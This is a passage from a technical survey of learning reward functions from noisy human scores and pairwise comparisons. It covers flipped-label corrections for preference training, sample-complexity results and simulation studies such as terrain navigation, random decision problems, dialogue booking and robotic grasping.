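$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n},\qquad \kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,\big(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big),$$

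where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both methods' risks are proportional to d/n, so the choice between them does not depend on the number of items or judgements. Comparing is sure to win if σ_c² exceeds 5σ_o²/κ², and scoring is sure to win if σ_c² is below 0.0008κσ_o².

These conditions don't settle which method is better over a wide range of noise levels. With B = 1 and σ_o = 4, comparing is guaranteed to do better only if σ_c is above 42, and scoring only if σ_c is below 0.05. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) leaves the exact boundary to future work.

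When the noise is large relative to the differences in quality, a standard calculation of statistical information narrows the gap. A comparison of two nearly equal items then contains 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a numerical report of their difference with the same noise. With many items, the risk per item is about (π/4)dσ_o²/n, so comparing wins when

$$\sigma_o < \sqrt{4/\pi}\;\sigma_c \approx 1.13\,\sigma_c .$$

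For a rater with σ_c = 2, comparisons are therefore better than scores only if σ_o is below 2.26. If she compared two drives by scoring each in her head and subtracting, σ_o would be √2 × 2 = 2.83, and asking for the scores would be better. Shah and colleagues infer from crowdworkers' answers that σ_o is below √2σ_c, but it has to be at least about 20% below for comparisons to be better.

Comparisons become much less informative when the items are far apart. If the true difference is 3σ_o, raters choose the better item 99.9% of the time, and each answer gives about 1/44 as much information about the size of the difference as it would if the items were equal. If B could be arbitrarily large, the minimax risk would be infinite. Scores do not have this weakness, so they suit trajectories of very different quality, and comparisons are better kept for similar ones.

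The error also depends on which pairs raters compare. In the 2016 paper, Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error is of order d²/n if raters compare every pair equally often, or compare every item with one common item. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n, because the items at the two ends are linked only through all the items between them. If no comparison links two groups of items, no number of labels is enough to estimate the scores of one group relative to the other.

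### What miscalibrated scores still reveal

The calculation above assumes that all raters use the scale in the same way. When they don't, a common remedy is to discard the scores and keep only each rater's ranking. Wang and Shah prove that this loses useful information however the raters use the scale, as long as each rater gives better items higher scores.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two raters each score a different one of two items, assigned at random. Neither rater sees both items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better and is right half the time. Always choosing the item with the higher score does no better if one rater scores everything above the other. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing for every possible pair of raters.

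Their rule is random. If the scores differ by x, it picks the higher-scored item with probability (1 + w(x))/2, where w is a function that rises with x but stays below 1, such as x/(1 + x). Suppose a lenient rater would give the better of two drives 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a strict rater would give them 0.3 and 0.1:

- If the lenient rater gets the better drive, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the rule is right 72% of the time.
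- If the strict rater gets the better drive, the scores are 0.3 and 0.8, and the rule is right 33% of the time.

The average is 52.8%. To see why it always exceeds 50%, let f₁ and f₂ be the two raters' scales, and let x₁ > x₂ be the true qualities. The better item leads by f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) under one assignment and by f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂) under the other. These leads add up to

$$[f_1(x_1)-f_1(x_2)]+[f_2(x_1)-f_2(x_2)]>0 .$$

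If one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger in magnitude. The rule relies more on large gaps than on small ones, so the correct lead helps more than the misleading one hurts.

The gain can be tiny. Dividing all the scores in the example by 100 lowers the success rate to 50.07%, and the theorem guarantees no minimum gain. When raters are well calibrated, the rule is also less accurate than trusting the higher score, because it sometimes overrules a higher score that was correct. Wang and Shah simulated two raters, one of whom added a full point to every score, and the best version of the rule made 9% fewer errors than guessing. With two perfectly calibrated raters, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while trusting the higher score would have made none.

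The same idea works for longer rankings. When each rater scores a random pair of items, Wang and Shah start from an order that fits all the raters' rankings, then apply the random rule to neighbouring items whose order the rankings don't determine. If every true order is equally likely, this recovers the full order more often than any method that uses only the rankings.

This result is compatible with the case for comparisons. Wang and Shah compare scores with the rankings implied by those same scores, whereas Shah and colleagues consider giving raters a different and possibly easier task. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdwork, where people's scores may disagree with their own comparisons. For reward learning, the most useful part of the result may be that its guarantee depends on random assignment and no longer holds if the lenient rater always gets the woodland drives.

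### Combining scores and comparisons

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) uses both forms of feedback in a single model called SCoRa. The model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose quality, θ₀, it estimates along with the reward weights. Items with quality above θ₀ tend to get positive ratings, and those below it negative ones.

Fageot and colleagues prove three properties of the most probable weights given the data:

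1. They are unique, because the model's normal prior makes the loss strongly convex.
2. Raising a rating never lowers that item's estimated quality relative to θ₀. Similarly, changing a comparison in an item's favour never reduces its estimated lead over the other item.
3. Adding or removing one judgement changes the estimates by a limited amount, provided that the judgements themselves have a maximum size.

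The third guarantee is loose. With separate qualities for each item, a prior variance of 1 and judgements between −1 and 1, it allows one edit to move the vector of qualities by as much as 4, or four prior standard deviations. None of the properties implies that the estimates are close to the truth. The basic model also uses a single θ₀ for all raters, so it does not account for some being more lenient or strict than others.

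The evidence that mixing ratings and comparisons helps comes from simulations. When Fageot and colleagues chose items at random and counted errors on all of them equally, a mix did no better than comparisons alone. Mixing helped when a few items were far better than the rest, accuracy on those items mattered most, and the learner used ratings, which took up less of the budget, to decide which items to compare. In one such setting, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and the items fell into five groups. With the largest budget, the weighted correlation with the true qualities rose from about 0.6 for either form alone to over 0.9 for a mix. Any split that gave each form at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

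### Fitting a reward to noisy preferences

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the usual way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model, called maximum likelihood, for linear rewards. Let x be the difference between two trajectories' feature totals, and let $\Sigma_D$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the n compared pairs. With probability at least 1 − q, and leaving out constants and a small regularisation term,

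$$(\hat w-w)^\top\Sigma_D(\hat w-w)\;\lesssim\;\frac{k+\ln(1/q)}{g^2\,n} .$$

The k/n rate is the same as for score regression. The new quantity is g, the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the return differences that can occur. The slope falls from 0.25 when the returns are equal to 0.0066 when they differ by 5, which again reflects how little a one-sided comparison reveals about the size of the difference.

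The left-hand side measures errors only in directions that the compared pairs cover. Suppose routes A, B and C have true returns of 1, 0 and −1, and raters compare A with B 1,000 times but C with B only once. With β = 1, C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood gives C the highest return that the model allows, and an agent trained on this reward chooses C, the worst route. More comparisons of A with B would not correct this error.

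Zhu and colleagues use pessimism to address this problem, as Ren and Xie do for scores. The learner evaluates each policy by the lowest return still compatible with the data. After 731 wins in 1,000, A's return relative to B is very unlikely to be below about 0.86. After a single win, C's could easily be as low as −2.9, so the pessimistic choice is A.

For linear rewards, let r be large enough that the true weights satisfy $(\hat w-w)^\top\Sigma_D(\hat w-w)\le r^2$. Let p be a policy's feature expectations minus those of a fixed reference policy, since preferences reveal only differences. If $\Sigma_D$ is invertible, the lowest compatible value is

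$$\hat w\cdot p-r\sqrt{p^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}p} .$$

The chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the optimal policy's pessimistic value. The optimal policy's pessimistic value is at most $2r\sqrt{p_*^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}p_*}$ below its true value. The loss therefore depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy, as with Ren and Xie's algorithm.

Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour during training. Zhu and colleagues interpret this penalty as a way of adding pessimism.

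### Correcting for flipped labels

A rater can press the wrong button even when two trajectories differ greatly in return, but the Bradley–Terry model treats such mistakes as almost impossible. If these slips reverse a fraction ε of all labels, a trajectory that would win with probability P appears to win with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P. With ε = 0.2, this apparent probability is never above 0.8, so under the model no two trajectories can appear to differ in return by more than ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

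This compression can change which policy looks best. Suppose raters compare three drives with a reference drive whose return is 0, and the true returns are 6, −1 and 1. A risky policy produces the first two drives equally often, for an average of 2.5, while a safe policy always produces the third. If 20% of the labels are flipped, then even with unlimited labels, maximum likelihood estimates the returns as 1.38, −0.57 and 0.57. The risky policy now averages 0.40, so the agent chooses the safe one.

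The correction replaces the loss for each label with a combination of that loss and the loss for the opposite label. Write ℓ for the loss on the true label and ℓ′ for the loss on its reverse. We want numbers a and b such that a × (loss for the recorded label) + b × (loss for its reverse) averages to ℓ. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε, so the average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(a\ell+b\ell')+\varepsilon(a\ell'+b\ell)=\big[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b\big]\ell+\big[(1-\varepsilon)b+\varepsilon a\big]\ell' .$$

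Setting the first bracket to 1 and the second to 0 gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε). The corrected loss is therefore

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{loss(label)}-\varepsilon\,\text{loss(reversed label)}}{1-2\varepsilon} .$$

Suppose the reward model gives the truly preferred trajectory a probability of 80%. Then ℓ = −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and ℓ′ = −ln 0.2 = 1.609. The table shows the corrected loss at several flip rates.

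| Flip rate ε | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is flipped | Average | Standard deviation | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 0.223 | 0.52 | 27 |
| 0.2 | −0.24 | 2.07 | 0.223 | 0.92 | 85 |
| 0.4 | −2.55 | 4.38 | 0.223 | 3.40 | 1,150 |
| 0.49 | −33.7 | 35.6 | 0.223 | 34.7 | 120,000 |

The corrected loss is always right on average, but its variance, ε(1 − ε)(ℓ′ − ℓ)²/(1 − 2ε)², tends to infinity as ε approaches one half, where the labels contain no information.

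*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies this correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO bases a response's reward on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model is. According to the paper, multiplying the corrected loss by 1 − 2ε leaves the best policy unchanged. This scaling shrinks the useful signal and the noise by the same factor.

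*Provably Robust DPO* also shows that an earlier "conservative" loss, (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′ for each recorded label, is biased. When labels are flipped at rate ε, its average equals that of the ordinary loss with a flip rate of 2ε(1 − ε), so 20% wrong labels have the same average effect as 32% would under the ordinary loss. The conservative loss still discourages extreme confidence, which can be useful for other reasons.

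The corrected loss can encourage extreme confidence. As the reward model becomes more confident in a recorded label, the subtracted term keeps growing, so the loss for that label falls without limit. When there are many labels for similar pairs, the flipped ones counteract this. But if each pair has only one label, a flexible model can lower its training loss indefinitely by fitting every label, including the flipped ones. An unbiased loss does not prevent this overfitting, so the method still needs regularisation or early stopping.

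### When the flip rate is wrong or varies

If the true flip rate is ε but the learner assumes ε′, the corrected loss behaves on average like the ordinary loss with a remaining flip rate of

$$\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'} .$$

Underestimating the noise rate is safer than overestimating it. If the true rate is 20%, assuming 10% leaves an effective rate of 12.5%, so the correction removes part of the bias. Assuming 30% leaves an effective rate of −25%, and the learner exaggerates differences in return instead of compressing them. For any two trajectories whose returns differ by more than 1.61, the loss then has no minimum, and training pushes their estimated difference towards infinity.

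The flip rate is hard to estimate from the labels alone. If one trajectory wins 74% of its comparisons with another, its true probability of winning could be 74% if no labels are flipped, or 90% if 20% are flipped. To distinguish these cases, the learner needs either a trusted set of labels or pairs so unequal that any disagreement must be a flipped label.

A single error rate also fails when errors depend on the features of a pair. Suppose raters make no errors on the easy half of the pairs and err 40% of the time on the hard half. Correcting for the average rate of 20% leaves a remaining error rate of −33% on the easy pairs and +33% on the hard ones, so the learner exaggerates differences in the easy half and compresses them in the hard half.

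*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. A pair with an estimate of one half has no influence on training. If the estimate is above one half, training reverses the label, unless the model is already confident that the recorded label is right, in which case the pair has little influence. The method depends on accurate estimates, which are hard to get when most raters make the same mistake about a pair, because their labels then look like a genuine preference.

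### A loss that tolerates flips

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, avoid estimating the flip rate. Their Soft-TAC loss for a pair is

$$L=1-y\tanh\!\big(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2)]\big),$$

where y is 1 if the rater preferred τ₁ and −1 if she preferred τ₂. As α grows, the loss approaches 0 for a correctly ordered pair and 2 for a wrongly ordered one, so training comes to minimise the number of disagreements with the raters.

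The losses for the two possible labels always add up to 2. If a pair's label flips with probability ε_x, its average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon_x)L+\varepsilon_x(2-L)=(1-2\varepsilon_x)L+2\varepsilon_x .$$

Flips therefore rescale the loss and add a constant. If the flip rate is the same for every pair, the best reward function does not change. If the rate varies, some pairs count for more than others, which could change the best reward function when no function orders every pair correctly. Muslimani and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some reward function does. Their theorem then covers any pattern of flip rates below one half in the limit of large α, including errors under the Bradley–Terry model, which are also flips with a probability below one half. The theorem concerns the average loss over all possible data, so a learned reward function can still overfit a small sample.

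The drawback of this tolerance is that only the order of the pairs matters. In the example with returns of 6, −1 and 1, a reward function that assigned 2, −3 and 1 would be just as good by this standard. Under that function, the risky policy would have a value of −0.5, and the safe one would again rank higher.

At finite α, Soft-TAC also gives little weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If the predicted difference is 5 in the wrong direction, the gradient with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.99 for the usual cross-entropy loss and 0.0002 for Soft-TAC with α = 1. The small gradient limits the damage from a flipped label, but also slows learning when the label is right and the model is wrong.

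In experiments with human preferences on three simulated control tasks, Soft-TAC had a better average than cross-entropy on all three, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In one of them, a lunar landing task with 148 labelled pairs, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy (p = 0.29).

The clearest gain was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where Soft-TAC cut the average best lap from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds. The labels came from recorded lap times, so they contained no rater mistakes. The learner could adjust only one weight, for progress along the track, and some pairs were inconsistent with any positive value of it. These pairs kept the weight down to 0.5 under cross-entropy, but had little effect under Soft-TAC, where the weight reached 7.0. The result is evidence that Soft-TAC can handle an oversimplified reward model, but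 the experiment did not test it with unreliable raters.

### How noise changes the value of more data

Ordinary losses can also order pairs well despite many flips. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. They assume that prompts form two clusters in the language model's internal representation, with opposite preferences in each. A random fraction ε of the N training labels is wrong. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly stays close to zero as long as

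$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}\right),$$

where c measures how tight the clusters are. If the unspecified constant were 1, tight clusters with c = 1 would tolerate 25% flips with 1,000 labels and 41% with 10,000. With looser clusters (c = 0.2), 10,000 labels would tolerate only 17%.

Uniform flips do little harm here because they weaken the evidence without changing the preferred response in each cluster. For a fixed c, the bound on the error falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, although keeping c fixed requires the clusters to tighten in proportion. The theorem concerns only ordering, so the learned differences can still be too small.

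Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward an agent can gain from M comparisons. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A budget K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gain over the starting policy is at most

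$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The best of m random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about pairs of responses outside the data. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed set of comparisons achieves a gain of the same order. Returns diminish steeply, since increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The formula suggests letting K grow no faster than ln(pM), because any further optimisation exploits errors in the learned reward.

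Bradley–Terry noise leaves the upper bound unchanged. The achievable gain keeps the same form, but its constant now depends on how large the noise is relative to σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the scripted teacher. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. A linear fit in √(ln M) still explained 95–96% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 97–99% without noise. For the smallest model, a linear fit in ln M matched the noisy results equally well, so the noisy results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact square root.

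The teacher got a third of the labels wrong, but its errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the training loss also assumed. Most of the errors were therefore in pairs with similar rewards, where a wrong choice does little harm. Reversing a random third of the labels would be a harsher test, because it would corrupt easy comparisons as often as close ones.

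## Simulations with known noise: linear rewards, few and many features

The theorems on score regression either allow for the worst possible errors or require large samples. Simulations show how the method performs with typical errors and a few dozen or a few hundred scores. In these tests, score regression tolerates large random errors when there are few features, but only small ones when features greatly outnumber scores.

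### Five terrain features

Burchfiel and colleagues divided their satellite image into 45 by 30 squares, which gives 1,350 states. They labelled every square by hand, from 10 for road to −10 for trees, and gave squares with mixed ground a label that roughly averaged the ground types by area. A scripted teacher computed the returns from these labels.

The learner had no access to the labels. Its five features for each square were the average probabilities that a pixel there was road, grass, dirt, shrub or tree. Burchfiel and colleagues estimated these probabilities from pixel colour, using small hand-marked samples of each kind of ground. Colour is an imperfect guide to terrain, so the true reward was only roughly a weighted sum of the features. In this respect the test is harder than the case the theorems assume.

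Each recorded drive started on a random square and moved at random. The teacher then multiplied the true return by a random factor:

$$\tilde v = v\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}U\right),\qquad U \text{ uniform between } -\eta \text{ and } \eta .$$

At η = 2, a drive worth 10 could receive any score from 0 to 20. Nine scored drives were still enough to learn a policy with almost 0.8 of the optimal value. The worst-case bound guarantees almost nothing here, because a scoring error can be as large as the return.

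The result is less surprising given that the agent can do well without learning the exact weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the best policy, and a vehicle that prefers road and avoids trees will take good routes even if the weights are far off. The noise also makes learning easier because it averages zero, never reverses the sign of a score, and shrinks as the return approaches 0, so a drive worth close to 0 gets an almost exact score. A human judge, however, might well be least certain about such middling drives.

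The figure of 0.8 is the learned policy's true value divided by the optimal policy's, and this ratio depends on where zero is on the reward scale. To keep the ratio between 0 and 1, Burchfiel and colleagues subtracted the lowest reward from all the rewards, making trees worth 0, dirt 10, grass 11 and road 20. The shift does not change which policy is best, but it raises the ratio for mediocre policies. If the optimal policy averaged 8 per step on the original scale, because it starts on a random square and has to reach a road, it would average 18 on the shifted scale. A policy with a ratio of 0.8 would then average 14.4, which is 4.4 on the original scale, or 55% of the optimum. A policy that stayed on dirt would have a ratio of 0.56. Burchfiel and colleagues report no baseline, such as the ratio for a random policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.8 is due to the scores.

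They also tested rounding the scores, using 30 random drives. With only five evenly spaced scores available, rounding can change a score by up to a tenth of the range, yet the mean ratio stayed above 0.8. A coarse scale seems to do little harm when there are only five features.

### 63,000 image features

Developers do not always know in advance which features matter. Burchfiel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with about 63,000 general-purpose image features and fitted the weights with LASSO. The features included colour histograms, the outputs of Gabor filters (which respond to edges and textures of a given size and orientation) and 512 numbers that summarise the layout of a scene.

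After 30 noiseless scores, the ratio was above 0.88. Performance remained good up to η = 0.25, where scores are wrong by at most 12.5%, and dropped noticeably at higher noise. With five features, the method had still worked when errors were eight times as large.

Thirty scores can be enough here because a good route does not require the right weights. A LASSO fit to 30 scores never needs more than 30 non-zero weights, and many image features are probably almost interchangeable. Several colour features could separate road from trees on this map, so the learner could pick the wrong one and still plan well. The policy was also tested on the same map as the scored drives.

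In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove that sparsity helps with pairwise comparisons much as it does with scores. When only s of k features are relevant, the best achievable squared error from n comparisons falls from order k/n to order s ln(k/s)/n. With five relevant features out of 100, the numerator drops from 100 to about 15. In their simulations, a scripted teacher compared items with 100 random features, making errors according to the Bradley–Terry model. Adding a LASSO penalty made the estimates more accurate than plain maximum likelihood, especially when few weights were non-zero or comparisons were scarce.

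Yao and colleagues also searched for the best penalty size and found that it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as their theory predicts. Burchfiel and colleagues used the same small penalty at every noise level, so the number of features may not be the only cause of the drop at high noise. However, Yao and colleagues drew each feature independently, which makes the relevant features easier to find than they would be in an image.

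Burchfiel and colleagues' hardest test asked whether a reward learned from flawed drivers on one half of the map would work on the other. Three simulated demonstrators drove on the left half. All of them chose the best direction 75% of the time and turned 90 degrees clockwise from it the rest of the time. They also had different handicaps:

- The first got stuck for good whenever it entered trees.
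- The second could get stuck too, but each attempt to escape succeeded half the time.
- The third had a 50% chance of moving in a random direction at every step.

The learner used LASSO to fit a reward function to noisy scores of the demonstrators' drives, without knowing how their vehicles behaved. A vehicle that moved reliably in all four directions then used this reward function on the right half.

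The first demonstrator's long stays in the trees could mislead IRL, but they help regression on scores, because a stuck vehicle accumulates almost nothing but tree features and gets a very low score. Burchfiel and colleagues report that the learned reward performed well on the right half, though they ran no other method there for comparison. Both halves come from one photograph, with the same camera and lighting, so a second image would have tested transfer more strictly.

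### Random decision problems

Because a single map might happen to suit the method, El Asri and colleagues generated 50 random decision problems, each with 100 states and five actions, where every action leads to one of ten possible next states. They drew each state's reward at random between 0 and 1 and set γ = 0.9, so returns lie between 0 and 10. Every state had its own feature, so the learner had to estimate 100 weights, and a score gave no information about states the trajectory had not visited. A random policy produced the trajectories, which lasted about 100 steps on average. The scripted teacher scored each trajectory by adding a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to its return and rounding the result to a whole number.

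With σ = 1, the loss in value fell towards zero as the number of scored trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000. The statistical bound for 100 features applies only from about 5,900 scores, so the method worked with far fewer scores than the theorem requires for its guarantee.

El Asri and colleagues then fixed the number of trajectories at 500 and raised σ from 0 to 5. The loss was small at low noise levels and grew with σ, as did its variation between runs.

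They describe σ = 1 as 10% of the highest possible score, which makes the noise sound milder than it is. A random policy visits good and bad states alike, so the returns of long trajectories cluster around 5. If the states visited are roughly independent, the standard deviation of these returns is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/12}{1-\gamma^2}}\approx 0.66 .$$

At σ = 1, the errors are therefore already larger than most of the differences between long trajectories. The regression succeeds by averaging over hundreds of scores.

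Such averaging requires errors that are independent and centred on zero, and both research groups simulated such errors. Real rating scales make them less likely because the scales have endpoints. At σ = 5, more than a quarter of the scores for a trajectory worth 5 would fall outside the range from 0 to 10. El Asri and colleagues' formula leaves these scores unchanged, but a judge using a scale from 0 to 10 would have to report the nearest endpoint. This lowers the average score of a very good trajectory and raises that of a very bad one, and collecting more scores does not remove the distortion.

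The simulations provide good evidence about random error and rounding but none about systematic error, because neither group simulated a judge with a consistent bias or a panel of judges with different standards. Every true return was also a discounted sum of state rewards, so the tests cannot show what happens when a judge scores a drive by its worst moment.

A single score per trajectory doesn't show which steps earned it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) proposed a model for studying whether scoring shorter pieces helps. It divides each trajectory into m segments and gives the agent feedback at the end of each. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated problem with 30 states, six actions and 24 steps. The agent learned from the sum of rewards in each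 segment, with m ranging from 1 to 24. Over 20,000 episodes, the total reward it missed compared with the optimal policy varied only mildly with m. If judges can report totals without bias, asking them to score every few steps may not be worth the effort.

### When demonstrations make scores unnecessary

Scoring takes a judge's time, and ordinary IRL can learn from the same trajectories without scores if the demonstrators are good enough. To find how good they must be, El Asri and colleagues simulated a demonstrator that acted optimally in some states and at random in the rest, and varied the proportion of states in which it acted optimally.

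They compared score regression with two IRL algorithms. Projection looks for a reward whose best policy has feature expectations close to the demonstrator's. SCIRL treats the demonstrator's choice of action in each state as a classification problem. The table shows the approximate share of states in which the demonstrator had to act optimally for each IRL algorithm to do as well as score regression.

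| Trajectories | Projection | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 40% |
| 500 | 80% | 55% |

The required share rises with the amount of data because additional scores keep improving the regression. Additional demonstrations also reduce random variation for IRL, but they repeat the demonstrator's mistakes. Scoring may be wasted effort with 300 trajectories from people who act well in most situations, but it is probably worthwhile with 500 from people of doubtful skill.

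These percentages apply to a demonstrator whose bad actions had no pattern. The required share could be higher for someone who kept making the same mistake.

### A dialogue system with simulated callers

El Asri and colleagues also applied score regression to an appointment-booking system, using scores derived from real ratings. *NASTIA* (2014) describes the system and the ratings, which 385 people gave to 1,734 dialogues on a scale from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that predicts a rating from the number of turns, the number of times speech recognition failed, the average recognition confidence and a measure of task completion. They then used this satisfaction model to score simulated dialogues, and learned a reward by score regression on those scores rather than directly on the ratings.

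The simulated caller and the system each had random preferences over 30 appointment slots, and the caller accepted only its five favorites. At each turn, the system could accept a slot, propose another or ask for one of two kinds of confirmation. The task completion score was the caller's preference for the chosen slot plus half the system's, so it ranges from 0 to 1.5 and is not a success rate.

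The baseline was a handcrafted policy that always asked for confirmation, then accepted any slot that fit the system's preferences well enough, or any slot after 15 turns. The other policies learned from 500, 1,000 or 1,500 scored dialogues.

| Policy | Estimated satisfaction | Turns | Recognition failures | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Learned, 500 dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
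| Learned, 1,000 dialogues | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned, 1,500 dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

With 1,500 dialogues, estimated satisfaction rose by 0.18 points, while task completion fell by 10%. El Asri and colleagues consider this a better compromise because long dialogues are known to annoy callers. They may be right, since the satisfaction model reflects how real people weighed length against success.

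However, the same satisfaction model provided both the training scores and the evaluation. If it overestimates how much people dislike an extra turn, the agent will learn to hurry callers, and the evaluation will count this as an improvement. The confidence intervals of less than 0.01 on the satisfaction figures do not account for such an error.

The satisfaction model also had to extrapolate. *DINASTI*, the paper that presents the rated dialogues, reports that they lasted 10.8 turns on average and that the system chose its actions at random. The learned policy's dialogues are less than half as long. New ratings from people who had used the learned policy would show whether they preferred it.

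Task completion may have fallen partly because the state recorded the system's preference for the slot under discussion but not the caller's, which counts twice as much towards completion. The learned reward could therefore penalise a long call directly, but not a slot that the caller merely tolerated. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, in *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*, treat this limitation as a major difficulty for the approach, because task completion influences users' ratings but the system cannot compute it during a call.

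### Choosing what to ask the judge

In all these experiments, the trajectories were fixed before the judge scored them. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) instead let a robot request scores while it learns. They also avoid the problem of too many dimensions differently from LASSO. They summarise a whole trajectory by a few numbers, called outcomes, and predict its rating from those rather than estimating a reward for each state. For a grasp, the outcomes are the forces at the fingertips.

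The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a regression method that assumes similar outcomes have similar ratings and also estimates its own uncertainty. Suppose the judge has given one outcome a rating R. Let c₀ be the variance of the true ratings before any data, β the variance of the judge's errors, and c the covariance between the rated outcome and a new one. The predicted rating and its variance are

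$$\mu=\frac{c}{c_0+\beta}\,R,\qquad \sigma^2=c_0-\frac{c^2}{c_0+\beta}.$$

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 100, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20, and the judge rates one trajectory 80. For another trajectory with the same outcome, the model predicts 77 with a standard deviation of 20. For an outcome different enough that c is 61% of c₀, it predicts 47 with a standard deviation of 80.

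After each batch of attempts, the algorithm picks the outcome most likely to beat the best so far. It requests a rating only if the judge has not rated that outcome and the uncertainty divided by the judge's noise exceeds a threshold λ. In the example, the ratios are about 1 and 4, so with λ = 1.3 it would request a rating only for the unfamiliar outcome. The algorithm therefore asks a noisier judge fewer questions about small differences.

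Daniel and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with five joints that had to reach a target. The true reward was 1,000 minus 100 times the distance to the target, and the scripted teacher's errors had a standard deviation of 20. Performance was stable up to λ = 1.3. Raising λ to 1.5 halved the number of questions but moderately reduced performance. A person who rated the movements on a sliding bar produced similar learning curves, which gives some support to using the scripted teacher. However, the teacher's errors had a standard deviation of only 2% of the maximum reward, making them much milder than those in El Asri and colleagues' simulations.

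When Daniel and colleagues tried to predict ratings directly from the movement's 100 adjustable parameters, learning had not produced a good solution after 50 ratings. Using a low-dimensional summary, with the five joint positions as outcomes, worked significantly better. But somebody has to choose suitable outcomes first, while LASSO can start from a large pool of candidates.

They also compared ratings with imperfect demonstrations on tasks where the arm had to pass through one or two given points. With one point, five ratings led to a reward of 995 and five demonstrations to 983. With two points, demonstrations did better at first (994 to 971), but after 20 of each, ratings were ahead (999 to 996).

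Finally, a real robot hand with 15 joints learned to pick up a weighted box without a camera. It learned a good grasp in each of three trials of 150 attempts, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the trial with 27 ratings, a thumb joint failed, so the robot had to find a new grasp and the algorithm requested ratings for it. A simple handcrafted reward based on total force also produced grasps that lifted the box, but they did not keep it in its original orientation. In a further trial, the robot learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the ratings from the first box trial. These trials had no true reward to compare with, so Daniel and colleagues sorted the grasps into failed, mediocre and good.

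The robot could only request ratings for things it had already done. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) removes that restriction by using descriptions of trajectories that never took place. A language model proposes a small set of features and a plausible range for each feature's total. The algorithm draws random totals from these ranges to describe imagined trajectories, selects pairs on which the reward functions that still fit the data disagree most, and requests a judgment of which trajectory in each pair is better. It fits a linear reward to these judgments. The method doesn't require finding a policy that produces the chosen totals, so it avoids the NP-hard search that Burchfiel and colleagues identified.

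Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, with preferences generated from a known reward. The method needed no more labels than one that compared real trajectories. Many of the imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, which doesn't affect a scripted teacher's labels but may make them harder for people to judge.

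## Simulations with suboptimal demonstrations: doing better than the demonstrator

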